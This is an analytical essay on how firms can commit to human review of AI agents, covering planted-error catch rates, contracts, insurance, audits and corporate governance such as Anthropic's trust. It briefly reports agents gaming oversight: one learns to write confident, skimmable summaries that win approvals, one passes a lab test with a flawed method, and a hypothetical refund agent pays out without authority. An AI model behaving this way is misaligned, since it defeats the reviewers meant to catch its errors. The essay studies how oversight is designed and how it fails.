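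If review costs $40,000 a month and prevents $120,000 of damage when reviewers pay attention, it stops being worthwhile once inattention cuts the damage prevented by more than two-thirds. The testers' fall from 17% to 5% over a long session was slightly larger than that.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that human review needs a different design, because overseeing an agent gradually erodes the skills and attention that the job requires. Reviewers get worse at judging work they rarely do themselves, and they stop looking for errors when they rarely find any. The paper also describes a feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim.

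They recommend, among other things, that reviewers record their own decision before they see the agent's, take enforced breaks, regularly do the task without AI, and have no stake in approving the result. They also want firms to drop output targets that discourage careful checking. Each of these measures would raise the cost of a refund review above $4, so competition would threaten them even more than it threatens ordinary approval.

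*The Oversight Fallacy*, a Data & Society report by Passi and Singh (2026), argues that people can intervene usefully only if they understand the agent, can see what it is doing and have real control over it. In their view, many products supply a pause button or an approval prompt without adequately meeting these conditions. In one of their examples, a team of five AI agents exchanged 90 messages, 7,230 words in total, to answer one question about presidents' birthplaces. Anyone checking how the agents got the answer would have had to read something as long as a research paper.

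Fieldwork in a computational biology lab shows how a quick check can miss a flawed method. Researchers asked an agent to average the speeds of a group of fruit flies with a light on and with it off. The agent used the speeds of just one fly, and by luck the result was close enough to pass the lab's automatic test. A researcher found the problem only by reviewing how the agent had done the work.

Samir Passi co-wrote both publications, so they are not independent. Neither tests whether the recommended changes would bring people's catch rate anywhere near 89%. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They respond that judging a search result is much easier than following an agent's plan as it runs. That is plausible, but it could equally be a reason to hand more of the checking to machines. They reply that training on human feedback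 can't replace oversight if the people giving the feedback have stopped paying attention.

Anthropic and its critics both think that routine approval prompts work badly. They disagree about what should replace them, and no experiment has yet compared a well-designed human review with an automated check. For now, a firm has little reason to bind itself to routine approval prompts. If a coding company had irrevocably promised that a human would approve every command, it would have kept a check that caught one dangerous command in seven, and might have ruled out a check that caught almost nine in ten.

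### Counting approvals or planting errors

The simplest promise is to have people approve a set number of decisions, such as all 10,000 large refunds each month. Approvals are easy to count, and the promise at least stops the firm from removing all its reviewers. But the firm can keep the promise with 30-second reviews, and it has to keep paying for them after the agent has improved.

A promise about how many errors reviewers catch is harder to meet by approving decisions without checking them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer notices. Anthropic's experiment was a test of this kind. The refund firm could mix 100 deliberately wrong decisions into the reviewers' monthly work, some paying fraudulent claims and some refusing valid ones, and promise that reviewers will catch at least 80 of them. The firm would cancel any planted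 decisions the reviewers missed before money moved.

At $4 a review, those 100 cases cost $400 a month. If reviewers actually catch 80% of errors, the measured rate will usually be between 72% and 88%. That is precise enough to detect a switch to 30-second reviews but not a slow decline from 80% to 75%. Using 400 planted cases would cost $1,600 and narrow the range to about four points either side of 80%.

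Firms and reviewers can game a catch rate. Reviewers who overturned every decision would catch every planted error, so the firm also has to promise that they won't overturn too many correct ones. The firm could plant only obvious errors, or reviewers could learn to recognise the planted cases and skim the others. Mitchell and colleagues warn about this kind of gaming, and about managers using the results to judge employees' performance. Outsiders also need some way to verify the figure, since a firm that plants the errors and counts the catches itself can choose its result.

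Planted cases can only cover the kinds of error that somebody has thought of. The fruit fly mistake passed a test whose designers had not expected it. Reviewers should therefore also check a random sample of ordinary claims from scratch, before seeing the agent's answer.

A catch rate could apply to the whole checking process, so the firm could meet it with people, software or both. The evidence from coding supports allowing that flexibility. The refund firm might sensibly promise a catch rate for all large refunds, along with human review of the random sample and of the few claims where a mistake would do the most harm. Human review of those few claims follows Anthropic's advice on high-stakes changes.

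### Loosening on a schedule

A firm can also promise in advance how its review will change. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health writes new prescriptions for acne. The state's earlier pilots covered only renewals. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports three stages of physician review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact until the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

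As in the state's earlier pilots, the company agreed to the conditions before it knew how strong the pressure to loosen them would be. The number of cases still limits what each stage can establish. If a physician finds no serious errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. After 500 without an error, it could still be as high as about 0.6%. That may be low enough for an acne cream, where a mistake often means irritated skin, but not for a drug that could kill one patient in 200. A schedule based only on patient counts would also loosen the conditions even if the first stage went badly. Legion's psychiatric pilot guards against that by requiring the system's decisions to match physicians' in a set share of cases.

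The test for dropping review should be strictest at the start, when the agent is least likely to be ready. Suppose the refund firm's test passes a reliable agent 80% of the time and wrongly passes an unreliable one with probability *a*. If the firm drops review only after a pass, its expected cost is 8*a*(1 − *q*) + 0.8*q*, where *q* is the chance that the agent is reliable, compared with 4*q* for a rigid rule. At *q* = 50%, the test is better than the rule as long as *a* is below 40%, so even a crude test helps. At *q* = 10%, *a* has to be below about 4.4%.

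A schedule also needs to let review return to an earlier stage. The refund firm should go back to one if it replaces the model behind its agent, because the old results are little evidence of how the new model will perform. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, raised a related concern about Doctronic's pilot. She warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes an AI tool after its adoption without the scrutiny it faced at first.

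A schedule is only as binding as the rules for changing it. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires Nolla to follow the safety protocol in its proposal. Either the company or the director of the state's AI office can propose an amendment, but the office, the state's licensing division and both of Nolla's legal entities must sign it before it takes effect. Neither Nolla nor an official who has become enthusiastic about the project can therefore shorten a stage alone.

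Other terms are easier to relax, because the company's general obligations apply "unless the Office determines otherwise in writing", and the AI office can therefore waive them without the licensing division. These obligations include a duty to follow the protocol's safeguards and a ban on terms of service that disclaim liability for harm. If the office waived both, a separate clause would still require Nolla to follow the protocol, but no other clause seems to ban the disclaimers.

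Neither patients nor the state's medical board is a party to the agreement. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of Doctronic's agreement only afterwards. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Frequently Asked Questions*, proposals now go to independent clinical experts and a working group from the board. The amendment clause in Nolla's agreement doesn't require either step for later changes.

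The clause also limits the state, which needs Nolla's signature to tighten the protocol. The state's strongest leverage may be that the agreement runs for only 12 months from launch. If early results are poor, the state can make stricter review a condition of any extension.

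## Contracts that make dropping review expensive

Utah can hold Nolla to its schedule because the company needs the state's permission to operate. The refund firm needs no such permission, so it has to give someone else the power to enforce its commitment to review, usually through a contract under which it loses something if it drops review.

*Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) calls whatever a firm puts at risk in this way a "hostage." *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (Williamson, 1985) shows why a firm might offer one voluntarily. Suppose a producer has to buy specialized equipment before it knows whether the customer will take delivery. The equipment costs $15 per unit ordered and has no other use, and making each unit costs another $20. On delivery day, the unit's value to the customer is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100.

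If the customer can cancel for free, the producer has to charge $50 to break even, and the customer cancels half the time. If the customer instead pays the producer $15 whenever it cancels, the producer can break even at $35. The customer then cancels only when the unit is worth less than the $20 it costs to make. Even after paying the cancellation fees, the customer comes out $17 ahead on an average order, compared with $12.50 when it can cancel for free.

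The refund firm is in the customer's position here, since it decides whether to go through with review after shoppers have already paid.

### How large the forfeit has to be

A hostage binds its giver to a promise if losing it would hurt the giver more than breaking the promise would help. *Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub, 2009) shows this with a simple game of trust. The hostage need not be money or part of a contract. In one of Raub's examples, an employer pays to train a new employee, who buys a house near the job. Leaving early would mean moving again, so the purchase reassures the employer that the employee will stay.

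In the refund firms' payoff table, Firm A gains $30,000 a month by dropping review if Firm B keeps its review, and $20,000 a month if B has dropped it. If A must forfeit more than $30,000 a month for dropping review, A does better by keeping it whatever B does.

That assumes somebody always notices a breach. If outsiders have only a 5% chance of discovering a month without review, the forfeit has to exceed $600,000, because 5% of $600,000 is $30,000. A firm in trouble might not be able to pay that. Abramowicz and Ayers (2010), in *Compensating Commitments*, suggest a deposit when later collection looks doubtful. If the firm borrows at 8% and the deposit earns 4%, tying up $600,000 costs it $2,000 a month. Better records would make the deposit much cheaper, since with a 50% chance of detection the forfeit only has to exceed $60,000.

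### A holder who won't sell a waiver

A large forfeit doesn't help if whoever holds it will waive it cheaply. Let *L* be what the holder itself loses in a month without review. As long as the forfeit is big enough to deter the firm, the holder collects nothing by insisting on it, so it should accept any payment above *L*. The firm will pay up to 3. The bond survives only if *L* is also above 3, which means that the holder has to lose more than $3 for each large refund that goes unreviewed. (If B has already dropped its review, a waiver is worth only 2 to A, so the holder can lose a little less.)

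The size of the forfeit doesn't appear in this condition, so a bigger one wouldn't stop the two parties from agreeing on a waiver.

The holder of a hostage may also be unwilling to carry out the threat. Friedman's *The Hostage Problem* retells a story from England's twelfth-century civil war, in which King Stephen took John Marshall's son William as security for a promise. John broke the promise and prepared for a siege. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he had another son and could make more. Stephen couldn't bring himself to do it. John valued William too little for the threat to bind him, and Stephen had nothing to gain by harming the boy.

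Abramowicz and Ayres propose selling the right to collect the forfeit to an investor. In their example, a dieter with a 40% chance of losing thirty pounds agrees to pay $10,000 if he fails. An investor would pay up to about $6,000 for the 60% chance of collecting. The dieter still has $10,000 at stake, but the commitment costs him much less. If investors saw a 10% chance that the refund firm would skip review in a given month, they would pay about $3,500 for the right to a $35,000 forfeit. A firm that kept its promise would keep the $3,500, and shoppers could infer from the price how much investors trusted it.

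Investors who profit from a breach have a strong reason to look for one, but they would also waive their claim if the firm offered them enough. An investor who expects to collect $3,500 on average would release the firm for $10,000. The contract would have to stop the firm from buying back the claim, and shoppers would need a way to check that the firm hadn't done so.

Such investors might also try to cause a breach. Williamson worried that the holder of a hostage can often find a technicality or withhold cooperation until the other side fails. One safeguard is to offer a hostage that the holder doesn't particularly want. For example, a king who loves his two daughters equally should hand over the one his enemy would be less keen to keep. The refund firm could similarly send its forfeits to a charity outside the contract, but then nobody would have much reason to collect them.

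### The premium

A bond doesn't change what B does, so A still pays the price of binding itself alone. It will sign only if customers pay it a premium of more than 2, or $20,000 a month, plus the cost of any deposit. (A bond that takes effect only when B posts one too would avoid this, but it needs B's cooperation.)

A bond is useful because customers pay when they buy and can't see whether a person reviews their claims months later. If they could check each month, the premium alone would be enough to keep A reviewing claims, since A would lose it by dropping review. The harder review is to observe, the more customers need the bond and the larger it has to be.

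Several kinds of contract could do the job of a bond. For the refund firm, they might look like this:

| Contract | Trigger | Who measures | Penalty | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Loan covenant** | Too few large refunds get a review in a quarter | The firm certifies, and the lender may check | The lender can demand repayment | Quarterly certificate |
| **Target-linked bond** | The firm misses a yearly target | The firm reports, and an outside verifier checks | Higher interest | Published yearly figure |
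| **Insurance** | A loss occurs while review has lapsed | The insurer's investigator | The insurer refuses the claim | Log of each approval |
| **Labor agreement** | Too few reviewers are on shift | The reviewers | Arbitration and back pay | Staff schedule |
| **Customer contract** | An audit finds missing or hurried reviews | The customer's auditor | A rebate, then termination | Review log with times |

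### Loan covenants

Smith and Warner (1979), in *On Financial Contracting*, examined the covenants in 87 American bond issues from the mid-1970s. About nine in ten limited further borrowing, and nearly a quarter limited dividends. None extensively restricted how the company ran its operations, which Smith and Warner attributed to the cost of using such restrictions. A covenant about who reviews refunds would be a restriction of this kind. A lender can see a company's debts in its accounts, but to check the reviews it would have to look at the work itself.

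Breaching a loan covenant can change what a company does, even if the lender never calls in the loan. *How Does Financing Impact Investment?* (Chava and Roberts, 2008) compares companies on either side of the limits that their loans set on measures such as net worth. Companies that fell into breach cut their investment sharply, as lenders used the threat of demanding repayment to intervene in management. But lenders use this power to protect their own money, so a lender worried about the refund firm's finances might well tell it to stop spending $40,000 a month on reviewers.

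Competition has also weakened covenants themselves. A "covenant-light" loan lacks the usual financial tests that the borrower must pass each quarter. The covenant-light share of new leveraged loans, which go to companies already deep in debt, rose from about 25% in 2007 to 70% in 2015, according to Becker and Ivashina (2016) in *Covenant-Light Contracts and Creditor Coordination*. The common explanation is that investors with a lot of money to lend competed for borrowers by asking less of them. Becker and Ivashina instead emphasize that a loan now has many more lenders, who find it hard to agree on what to do after a breach. The figures somewhat overstate the change, because banks often keep a financial test on the credit line that accompanies such a loan (Berlin, Nini and Yu, 2020).

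A refund covenant would probably fail the waiver condition anyway. Suppose that dropping review adds a 0.1% chance each month of a lawsuit that wipes out half of a $10 million loan. The lender's expected loss is $5,000 a month, or 50 cents per large refund. It should be willing to sell a waiver for far less than the $30,000 a month the firm gains, and lenders change the terms of most loans before they fall due. The lender would refuse only if the chance of such a lawsuit rose by at least 0.6 percentage points a month, or about 7 a year. A rise that large is possible at a company whose agents prescribe drugs, but unlikely at one whose agents refund shoes. For now, a covenant on human review of AI agents is only an idea.

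### Bonds with a penalty rate

A sustainability-linked bond pays investors more interest if the company misses an environmental or social target. The Italian energy company Enel issued the first in 2019. In April 2024 it confirmed that it had missed its 2023 target for emissions per unit of electricity generated, so the interest rate on ten of its bonds rose by 0.25 percentage points, as the pensions magazine IPE reported. Enel blamed the miss on extra coal generation after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, according to TwentyFour Asset Management's *Small miss for Enel, big step for the sector*.

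The penalty took effect as the contract required once Enel published the figure that triggered it, and no investor had to decide whether to punish the company. The affected bonds beat Enel's other bonds by an average of 0.59% after the company confirmed that it had missed its target. Investors who earn more when a company misses a target have no reason to waive the penalty for free, and Enel could hardly have negotiated a private waiver with the holders of ten different bonds. This makes the penalty harder to escape than one in a bank loan.

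But the penalty was small. GlobalCapital's *After its step-up, Enel should issue an SLB* (2024) puts the affected bonds at €10.2 billion, so the extra interest was about €25 million a year. Enel's ordinary profit for 2023 was roughly €6.5 billion. The rate on a €13.5 billion credit facility tied to the same target rose by only 0.05 percentage points, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024).

With Enel's 0.25-point rate increase, a refund firm with $10 million of such bonds would pay about $2,100 a month for missing its target, compared with a gain of $30,000. For the penalty to match the gain, the firm would need $144 million of bonds, or the rate on its $10 million would have to rise by 3.6 points.

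Researchers have found other weaknesses in these bonds. In *Who Pays for Sustainability?*, Kölbel and Lambillon (2022) compared early examples with ordinary bonds from the same companies. They found that many issuers saved more through the lower starting rate than they could lose in penalties for missing the target. In *Structural Loopholes in Sustainability-Linked Bonds*, Ul Haq and Doumbia (2022) pointed to late target dates, which leave few years of penalty interest, and to clauses that let a company repay the bond early.

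Analysts at the ratings firm Sustainable Fitch told investors that Enel's miss showed the target had been ambitious, but a war can also make a company miss an easy target. An investor at the Danish pension fund PensionDanmark told IPE that companies that miss unrealistic targets may stop trying. A refund firm that missed its yearly target in June would be tempted to give up too for the rest of the year, unless the penalty grew with each further unreviewed refund.

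No company appears to have issued a bond tied to human review of AI agents. A firm that wanted to issue one could tie it to the share of planted errors its reviewers catch, which an outside verifier could test directly.

### Insurance

An insurer usually looks closely at a company's precautions only after something has gone wrong. If the refund firm's liability policy required human approval of every large refund, the firm could drop review without penalty until a claim arrived. Suppose it faces a 0.5% chance each month of a $4 million lawsuit over wrongly refused refunds. Losing its cover would then cost it $20,000 a month on average, less than the $30,000 it gains by dropping review. If the chance were 0.8%, the average cost would be $32,000, and the firm would lose money by dropping review.

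The insurer has a reason to enforce the condition, because refusing the claim saves it $4 million. It may even refuse over a few missed approvals that had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Under Britain's Insurance Act 2015, however, an insurer generally can't rely on a broken condition that couldn't have increased the risk of the loss that actually happened. A refusal punishes the firm, but it may also leave the shoppers who sued the firm with nobody able to pay them.

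There is no well-known case of an insurer refusing a claim because human review of an AI agent had lapsed. The closest precedent is from cyber insurance. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer hit by ransomware. The manufacturer had said in its application that it used multi-factor authentication, and Travelers said it mostly didn't. The manufacturer agreed to the cancellation. A deployer takes a similar risk if it tells its insurer that a person approves every refund over $200 but half its staff have switched off the approval prompts.

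Many insurers would rather not cover AI at all. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes a definition broad enough to include any trained system that can create text, images or code. AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American had also asked regulators to let them limit their liability for claims involving AI, according to S&P Global. The law firm Fenwick says that policies that were once silent about AI are starting to address it explicitly, more often to exclude it than to cover it.

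These exclusions would affect a refund firm differently. One of Verisk's main forms removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes harms such as libel. A wrongly refused refund is normally none of those. Berkley's form is far wider. P&C Insurance Executive Intelligence reports that it applies to policies covering directors, professional errors and fiduciary duties, and excludes any claim arising from anyone's use of AI. Other policies may still cover some losses. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) gives the example of a logistics platform whose AI fails and disrupts a supply chain, a loss that cyber or property insurance might cover.

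An insurer that excludes all AI claims has no reason to care whether a person checks the agent. The firm bears those losses itself, which gives it some incentive to be careful, but keeping review doesn't lower its premium.

Fortune (2025) reported the launch of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which had raised $15 million to combine a safety standard for AI agents with audits and insurance. The voice AI company ElevenLabs has since announced insurance for its agents, which it obtained by getting certified under AIUC's standard, AIUC-1 (*ElevenLabs Introduces AI Agent Insurance for Enterprise Voice AI Deployment*). AIUC-1 is therefore the best guide to what a company must do to get this kind of insurance.

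AIUC's standard doesn't require a company to keep human approval. The July 2026 version is included in *Response to Consultation*, which AIUC sent to the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators. The standard divides the controls under each requirement into "shoulds" and "mays". Limits on the size and rate of an agent's transactions are a "should", but human approval for sensitive operations is a "may". The whole requirement to flag high-risk outputs for human review is optional.

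AIUC describes a hypothetical refund agent that tries to pay out money without authority. It suggests a list of approved tools, transaction limits and a record of every action, with human approval as an optional supplement. A refund company could therefore earn the certificate without a person approving anything. That may be reasonable, given how badly people did in Anthropic's experiment with approval prompts. AIUC-1 also requires outside experts to test at least every three months whether an agent can take unauthorized actions, which is closer to measuring a catch rate than to counting approvals.

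Evidence is the weaker point. Companies should log what their agents do, but recording each human approval and making the log tamper-evident are again optional. A deployer that promised human review might therefore lack the records an insurer would need to decide whether the review had lapsed. AIUC recommends to the regulators that firms reassess an agent after any change to its approval thresholds, though as of July 2026 this was only a recommendation. If insurers wrote it into their policies, raising an approval threshold from $200 to $500 would at least involve someone from outside the firm.

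AIUC helps write the standard, runs some of the tests, issues the certificate and sells insurance. The security specialist Lenny Zeltser compares this to the conflict of interest that helped inflate credit ratings before 2008. AIUC's founders answer that they would lose money on any certified agent that caused losses. This exposure is a better safeguard than the rating agencies had, provided AIUC keeps a good share of the losses instead of passing them on to other insurers. AIUC itself warned the regulators that relying on a few certifiers could create "correlated false confidence".

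### Reviewers with a contract

Reviewers would lose their jobs if the firm dropped human review, so they might be determined enforcers of a contract that requires it. American railroads have long had union agreements that set minimum train crews. Nobody needs an auditor to find a breach, because the workers know at once when a train is missing its conductor.

The unions have granted waivers when offered enough money. Freight crews shrank from four or five people to two over several decades, partly in exchange for buyouts and extra pay for the workers who stayed. But ordinary members can block a deal that their leaders support. In 2014, BNSF Railway and union negotiators agreed to let trains on some routes run with only an engineer on board, but the members voted the deal down.

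In the refund example, the reviewers together earn $40,000 a month. If they couldn't find other work, they would lose $4 for each large refund, while the firm would gain only $3 by dropping a review that is still needed, so no payment could satisfy both sides. If they could earn three quarters as much elsewhere, they would lose only $1 and would probably accept a payment. A staffing agreement that fixed the number of reviewers per thousand claims would also prevent the firm from keeping review in name while doubling each reviewer's caseload.

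However, reviewers lose just as much from dropping review that has become useless. Firemen tended the boilers on steam locomotives, and a 1937 agreement kept them on many diesel locomotives, which have no boiler fire to tend. The railroads spent years trying to end the practice, and in 1963 Congress had to impose arbitration, which allowed them to phase out about 90% of the firemen's jobs in freight and yard service. A union agreement on AI review could also easily outlast the need for review. Such an agreement would be new, and many people who check refunds work for outside contractors and have no union.

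### Customers who can audit

A business customer is better placed to hold the firm to its commitment. Suppose the refund firm handles claims for online shops, each of which loses sales when the agent wrongly refuses a shopper. In the earlier example, shoppers lose $11 for every large refund that needed review and didn't get it. If $5 of that loss falls on the shop through lost sales, the shop won't accept $3 to waive review. Once reviewers no longer catch anything, the shop loses nothing by waiving review and can release the firm from its commitment.

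| Holder of the promise | Loss per refund if review is still needed | Loss per refund if review is useless | Likely response to a request for a waiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lender** | $0.50 | $0 | Sells it in both cases |
| **Insurer covering only the firm's own fraud losses** | $1 | $0 | Sells it in both cases |
| **Reviewers with no other work** | $4 | $4 | Refuse in both cases |
| **Business customer** | $5 | $0 | Grants it only when review is useless |

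The firm gains $3 per refund in the first situation and $4 in the second, or $4 in both if an insurer covers its fraud losses. Only the business customer reliably tells the two situations apart, and it needs audit rights to know which one it is in. A customer could plant wrong decisions among the claims or check how long each review took. If the firm had skipped 5% of its reviews, a random sample of 60 claims would have about a 95% chance of including at least one skipped review.

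Audit rights are already common. European data protection law obliges companies that process personal data for others to accept audits. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks to secure inspection and audit rights from technology suppliers that support critical functions. According to AIUC, the Financial Stability Board's draft guidance of June 2026 discusses pooled audits, in which several customers share the work. But these rights mostly serve other purposes, such as checking security. To use them to check human review, a customer needs a contract that sets a review threshold, and there is no prominent public example of such a contract for an AI agent.

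Some AI developers contractually require their customers to provide human review. For consumer-facing uses in fields such as law, health care and insurance, the Anthropic usage policy that took effect in September 2025 required a qualified professional to review the AI's advice or decisions before they became final. Deployers who broke this rule could lose access to the model. Anthropic can see what a deployer sends to Claude, but not whether a lawyer read the answer. It also earns more when deployers automate more, so apart from damage to its reputation, it has less to lose from a lapse in review than the deployer's own customers do.

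Ordinary shoppers lose the most when review lapses, but someone with one $300 claim every few years won't audit a refund department. They would depend on a larger customer whose interests match theirs. A shop that sells mostly to regular buyers might protect them well, but one that sells to tourists would lose little trade by refusing a refund, so it might drop review to save the $3.

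## Charters, trustees and laws that hold a firm to its word

Shoppers who can't audit a firm's refund department, and have no larger customer to do it for them, need someone else to stop the firm from dropping human review. A company's charter can let people who don't profit from dropping review decide whether to keep it. The law can punish a firm that breaks a public promise of review, and can require firms that never made such a promise to conduct review.

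### Giving the decision to someone else

The theory comes from central banking. A government that wants more jobs is tempted to let inflation rise above what people expect. People foresee this and raise wages and prices in advance, so inflation rises but employment doesn't. Rogoff proposed handing monetary policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does, in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985).

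In a simple version of the model, only unexpected inflation raises output. The policymaker wants output to be *k* percentage points above its normal level and weights avoiding inflation *b* times as heavily as hitting that output goal. Average inflation is then *k*/*b*, and a share *b*/(1 + *b*) of any shock, such as a jump in oil prices, falls on output. With *k* = 2 and *b* = 1, inflation averages 2% and half of each shock falls on output. A central banker with *b* = 4 lowers average inflation to 0.5%, but 80% of each shock then falls on output.

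If the public puts a weight of 1 on inflation, a banker who puts a slightly higher weight on it lowers average inflation noticeably and handles shocks almost as well, so some extra strictness is always better than none. But a banker who cared only about inflation would let every shock fall fully on output. Rogoff therefore concluded that the best weight is higher than the public's but not infinite.

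The refund firm could likewise appoint an outsider to decide whether review continues. As before, dropping review gains the firm $3 per large refund and costs shoppers $11 if review is still needed, or gains $4 and costs them nothing if it has become useless, which has probability *q*. Suppose the delegate counts each dollar that shoppers lose as *w* dollars of the firm's money. The delegate drops review when

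3 + *q* > 11*w*(1 − *q*).

| Weight on shoppers' losses (*w*) | Delegate drops review once *q* exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 (the firm's own view) | Drops it at once |
| 0.5 | 38% |
| 1 | 67% |
| 5 | 93% |

A delegate with a weight of 1 drops review exactly when doing so produces a net benefit for everyone combined. A consumer campaigner with a weight of 5 would waste a lot of the firm's money, but might still be worth appointing if shoppers wouldn't trust anyone more balanced.

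Alesina and Summers found in 1993 that countries with more independent central banks tended to have lower inflation in the decades after the Second World War, and that their growth was no worse. The economist Adam Posen doubted that independence was the cause. He thought countries with a strong lobby against inflation, especially in finance, got both low inflation and an independent bank. Bennett McCallum objected in 1995 that delegation only relocates the problem, because a government tempted to inflate is also tempted to overrule the banker. Much therefore depends on how hard it is to overrule the banker.

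### Benefit corporations and Etsy

A public benefit corporation is a company whose charter names a public purpose. Its directors have to balance that purpose against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of the people the company affects. Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, created the form in 2013.

This changes what directors may consider much more than what they must do. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Directors are protected if they had no personal interest in the decision, informed themselves, and chose something a person of sound judgment could approve. If the refund firm's directors heard a presentation on the agent's accuracy, discussed the shoppers and then dropped review, a court would almost certainly let the decision stand.

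Such lawsuits are so rare that directors have hardly any court decisions to guide them. Shareholders who want more profit have no reason to sue, and shoppers who lose from a lapse in review can't sue. A company can also give up its status. Since 2020, Delaware has required only the board's approval and a majority of the voting shares for this, unless the charter sets a higher bar.

Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, shows how investor pressure can undermine a weaker version of the same commitment. In 2012 it earned B Corp certification, which the nonprofit B Lab awards for social and environmental performance. B Lab also expects certified companies to become benefit corporations where the law allows, and Etsy, which went public in 2015, had until 2017 to do so.

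In May 2017, after poor results and public criticism from a hedge fund, Etsy's board replaced its chief executive. The company cut more than a fifth of its staff within about two months. In November it announced it would not convert to a public benefit corporation, and its B Corp certification lapsed. The new chief executive, Josh Silverman, said conversion was complicated and untested for a listed company. His objection was reasonable, since conversion then required approval from holders of two thirds of the shares. After Delaware relaxed the rule, the software company Veeva converted in 2021 with about 99% of the votes cast in favor.

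Etsy kept its certificate voluntarily until keeping it would have meant changing the company's charter, and then let it go. Even under a benefit corporation's charter, the directors could have considered the staff's interests and still cut the same number of jobs.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a benefit corporation but thought this was not enough. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by Anthropic in 2023, explains that the form lets directors weigh the public interest but leaves them accountable only to shareholders. The company therefore created a trust, designed to have five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, and gave it a special class of shares with the power to elect directors.

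Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for the listing, describes how the founders and the Trust divide control. The Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board, but its shares carry no vote on general matters. The seven founders, through a company they own, hold a separate share that gives them 50.1% of the votes on those matters and on the remaining directors. The Trust fills four of the board's seven seats, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

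The Trust mostly doesn't make the decisions people worry about. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, under the filing, the Trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. It picks most of the directors, and they supervise the executives, who decide what to release. Kevin Frazier, a law professor interviewed by Stokel-Walker, had seen no explicit requirement for executives to defer to the board on a dangerous model.

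Anthropic's scaling policy, its own rules for managing dangerous capabilities, normally lets the chief executive and a designated officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. But Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, points out that both the board and the Trust must explicitly approve risk reports that rely heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds relatively little to the risk that other AI systems pose anyway. Requiring an outsider's consent for these reports is sensible because competition encourages companies to make this argument. A refund manager could use much the same argument to justify dropping human review after a rival had done so.

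#### Who the trustees are

A trustee with no shares has no financial reason to want a fast release, but need not dislike one the way Rogoff's central banker dislikes inflation. Anthropic relies on choosing people who will care about the mission, which Frazier calls "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". In July 2026 the trustees added Ben Bernanke, who chaired the US Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014. Anthropic (2026) emphasized his experience with economic disruption. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), doubts that the Trust has enough relevant expertise and considers it a good governance body but "not an AI safety body".

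Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, and trustees have since elected their successors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), the outside lawyers who designed the arrangement, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trustees must consult the company's directors and chief executive before electing a successor. The trustees can ask the company for information, though it may withhold some, for instance to protect customers' secrets. They serve one-year terms, whereas a governor of the Federal Reserve can serve for 14 years. Because the other trustees control reappointment, the short term mainly means that an isolated trustee can soon lose the seat. It would be a serious weakness if the company controlled reappointment.

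The Trust can also lose its board majority by being slow to fill a seat. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong forum post by loops (2026), one of the Trust's four seats was vacant in early October 2026. That left three directors the Trust had elected and three it had not. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties.

#### Who can overrule it

In 2023 the arrangement had a "failsafe" that let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent. The required majority rose over time. As late as June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that a supermajority of investors could end the arrangement. loops found no such override in the October charter and presumed it was in the trust agreement, which was not yet public.

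The listing seems to have changed who holds this power. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the Trust if the employees join them. Employees hold a class of shares with a vote on a few specified matters. This arrangement resembles the central bank in Lohmann's model, which a government can overrule but not easily, because the founders would have to persuade the employees first.

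Staff and investors might not find it very hard to overturn a board's decision. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. The staff revolted, investors pressed for his return, and four days later he was back, while most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. An independent review concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not a concern about safety. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how staff would react if a board blocked a dangerous model. But employees were legally free to accept the board's decision, and they overwhelmingly sided with Altman.

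The founders may sincerely want to restrain Anthropic, and may want this more than the trustees do, but a commitment has to hold even when the founders don't want restraint.

#### Who can enforce it

According to Sharma, an outside shareholder or group that thinks the trustees have ignored their duties can sue only if it holds at least 10% of the votes outside the Trust's and founders' special shares, has held them for a year, and keeps them throughout the lawsuit. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion. If two thirds of that were in voting shares, a 10% stake would cost $100 billion. Suing the directors over how they balance the public benefit is a separate case. Under Delaware's general rule, $2 million in shares is enough to bring it, but it is very hard to win.

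The trustees, the company and the founders' vehicle can each also enforce the agreement, but the general public, which the Trust exists to benefit, cannot. Securities law lets investors sue over material misstatements in Anthropic's filing.

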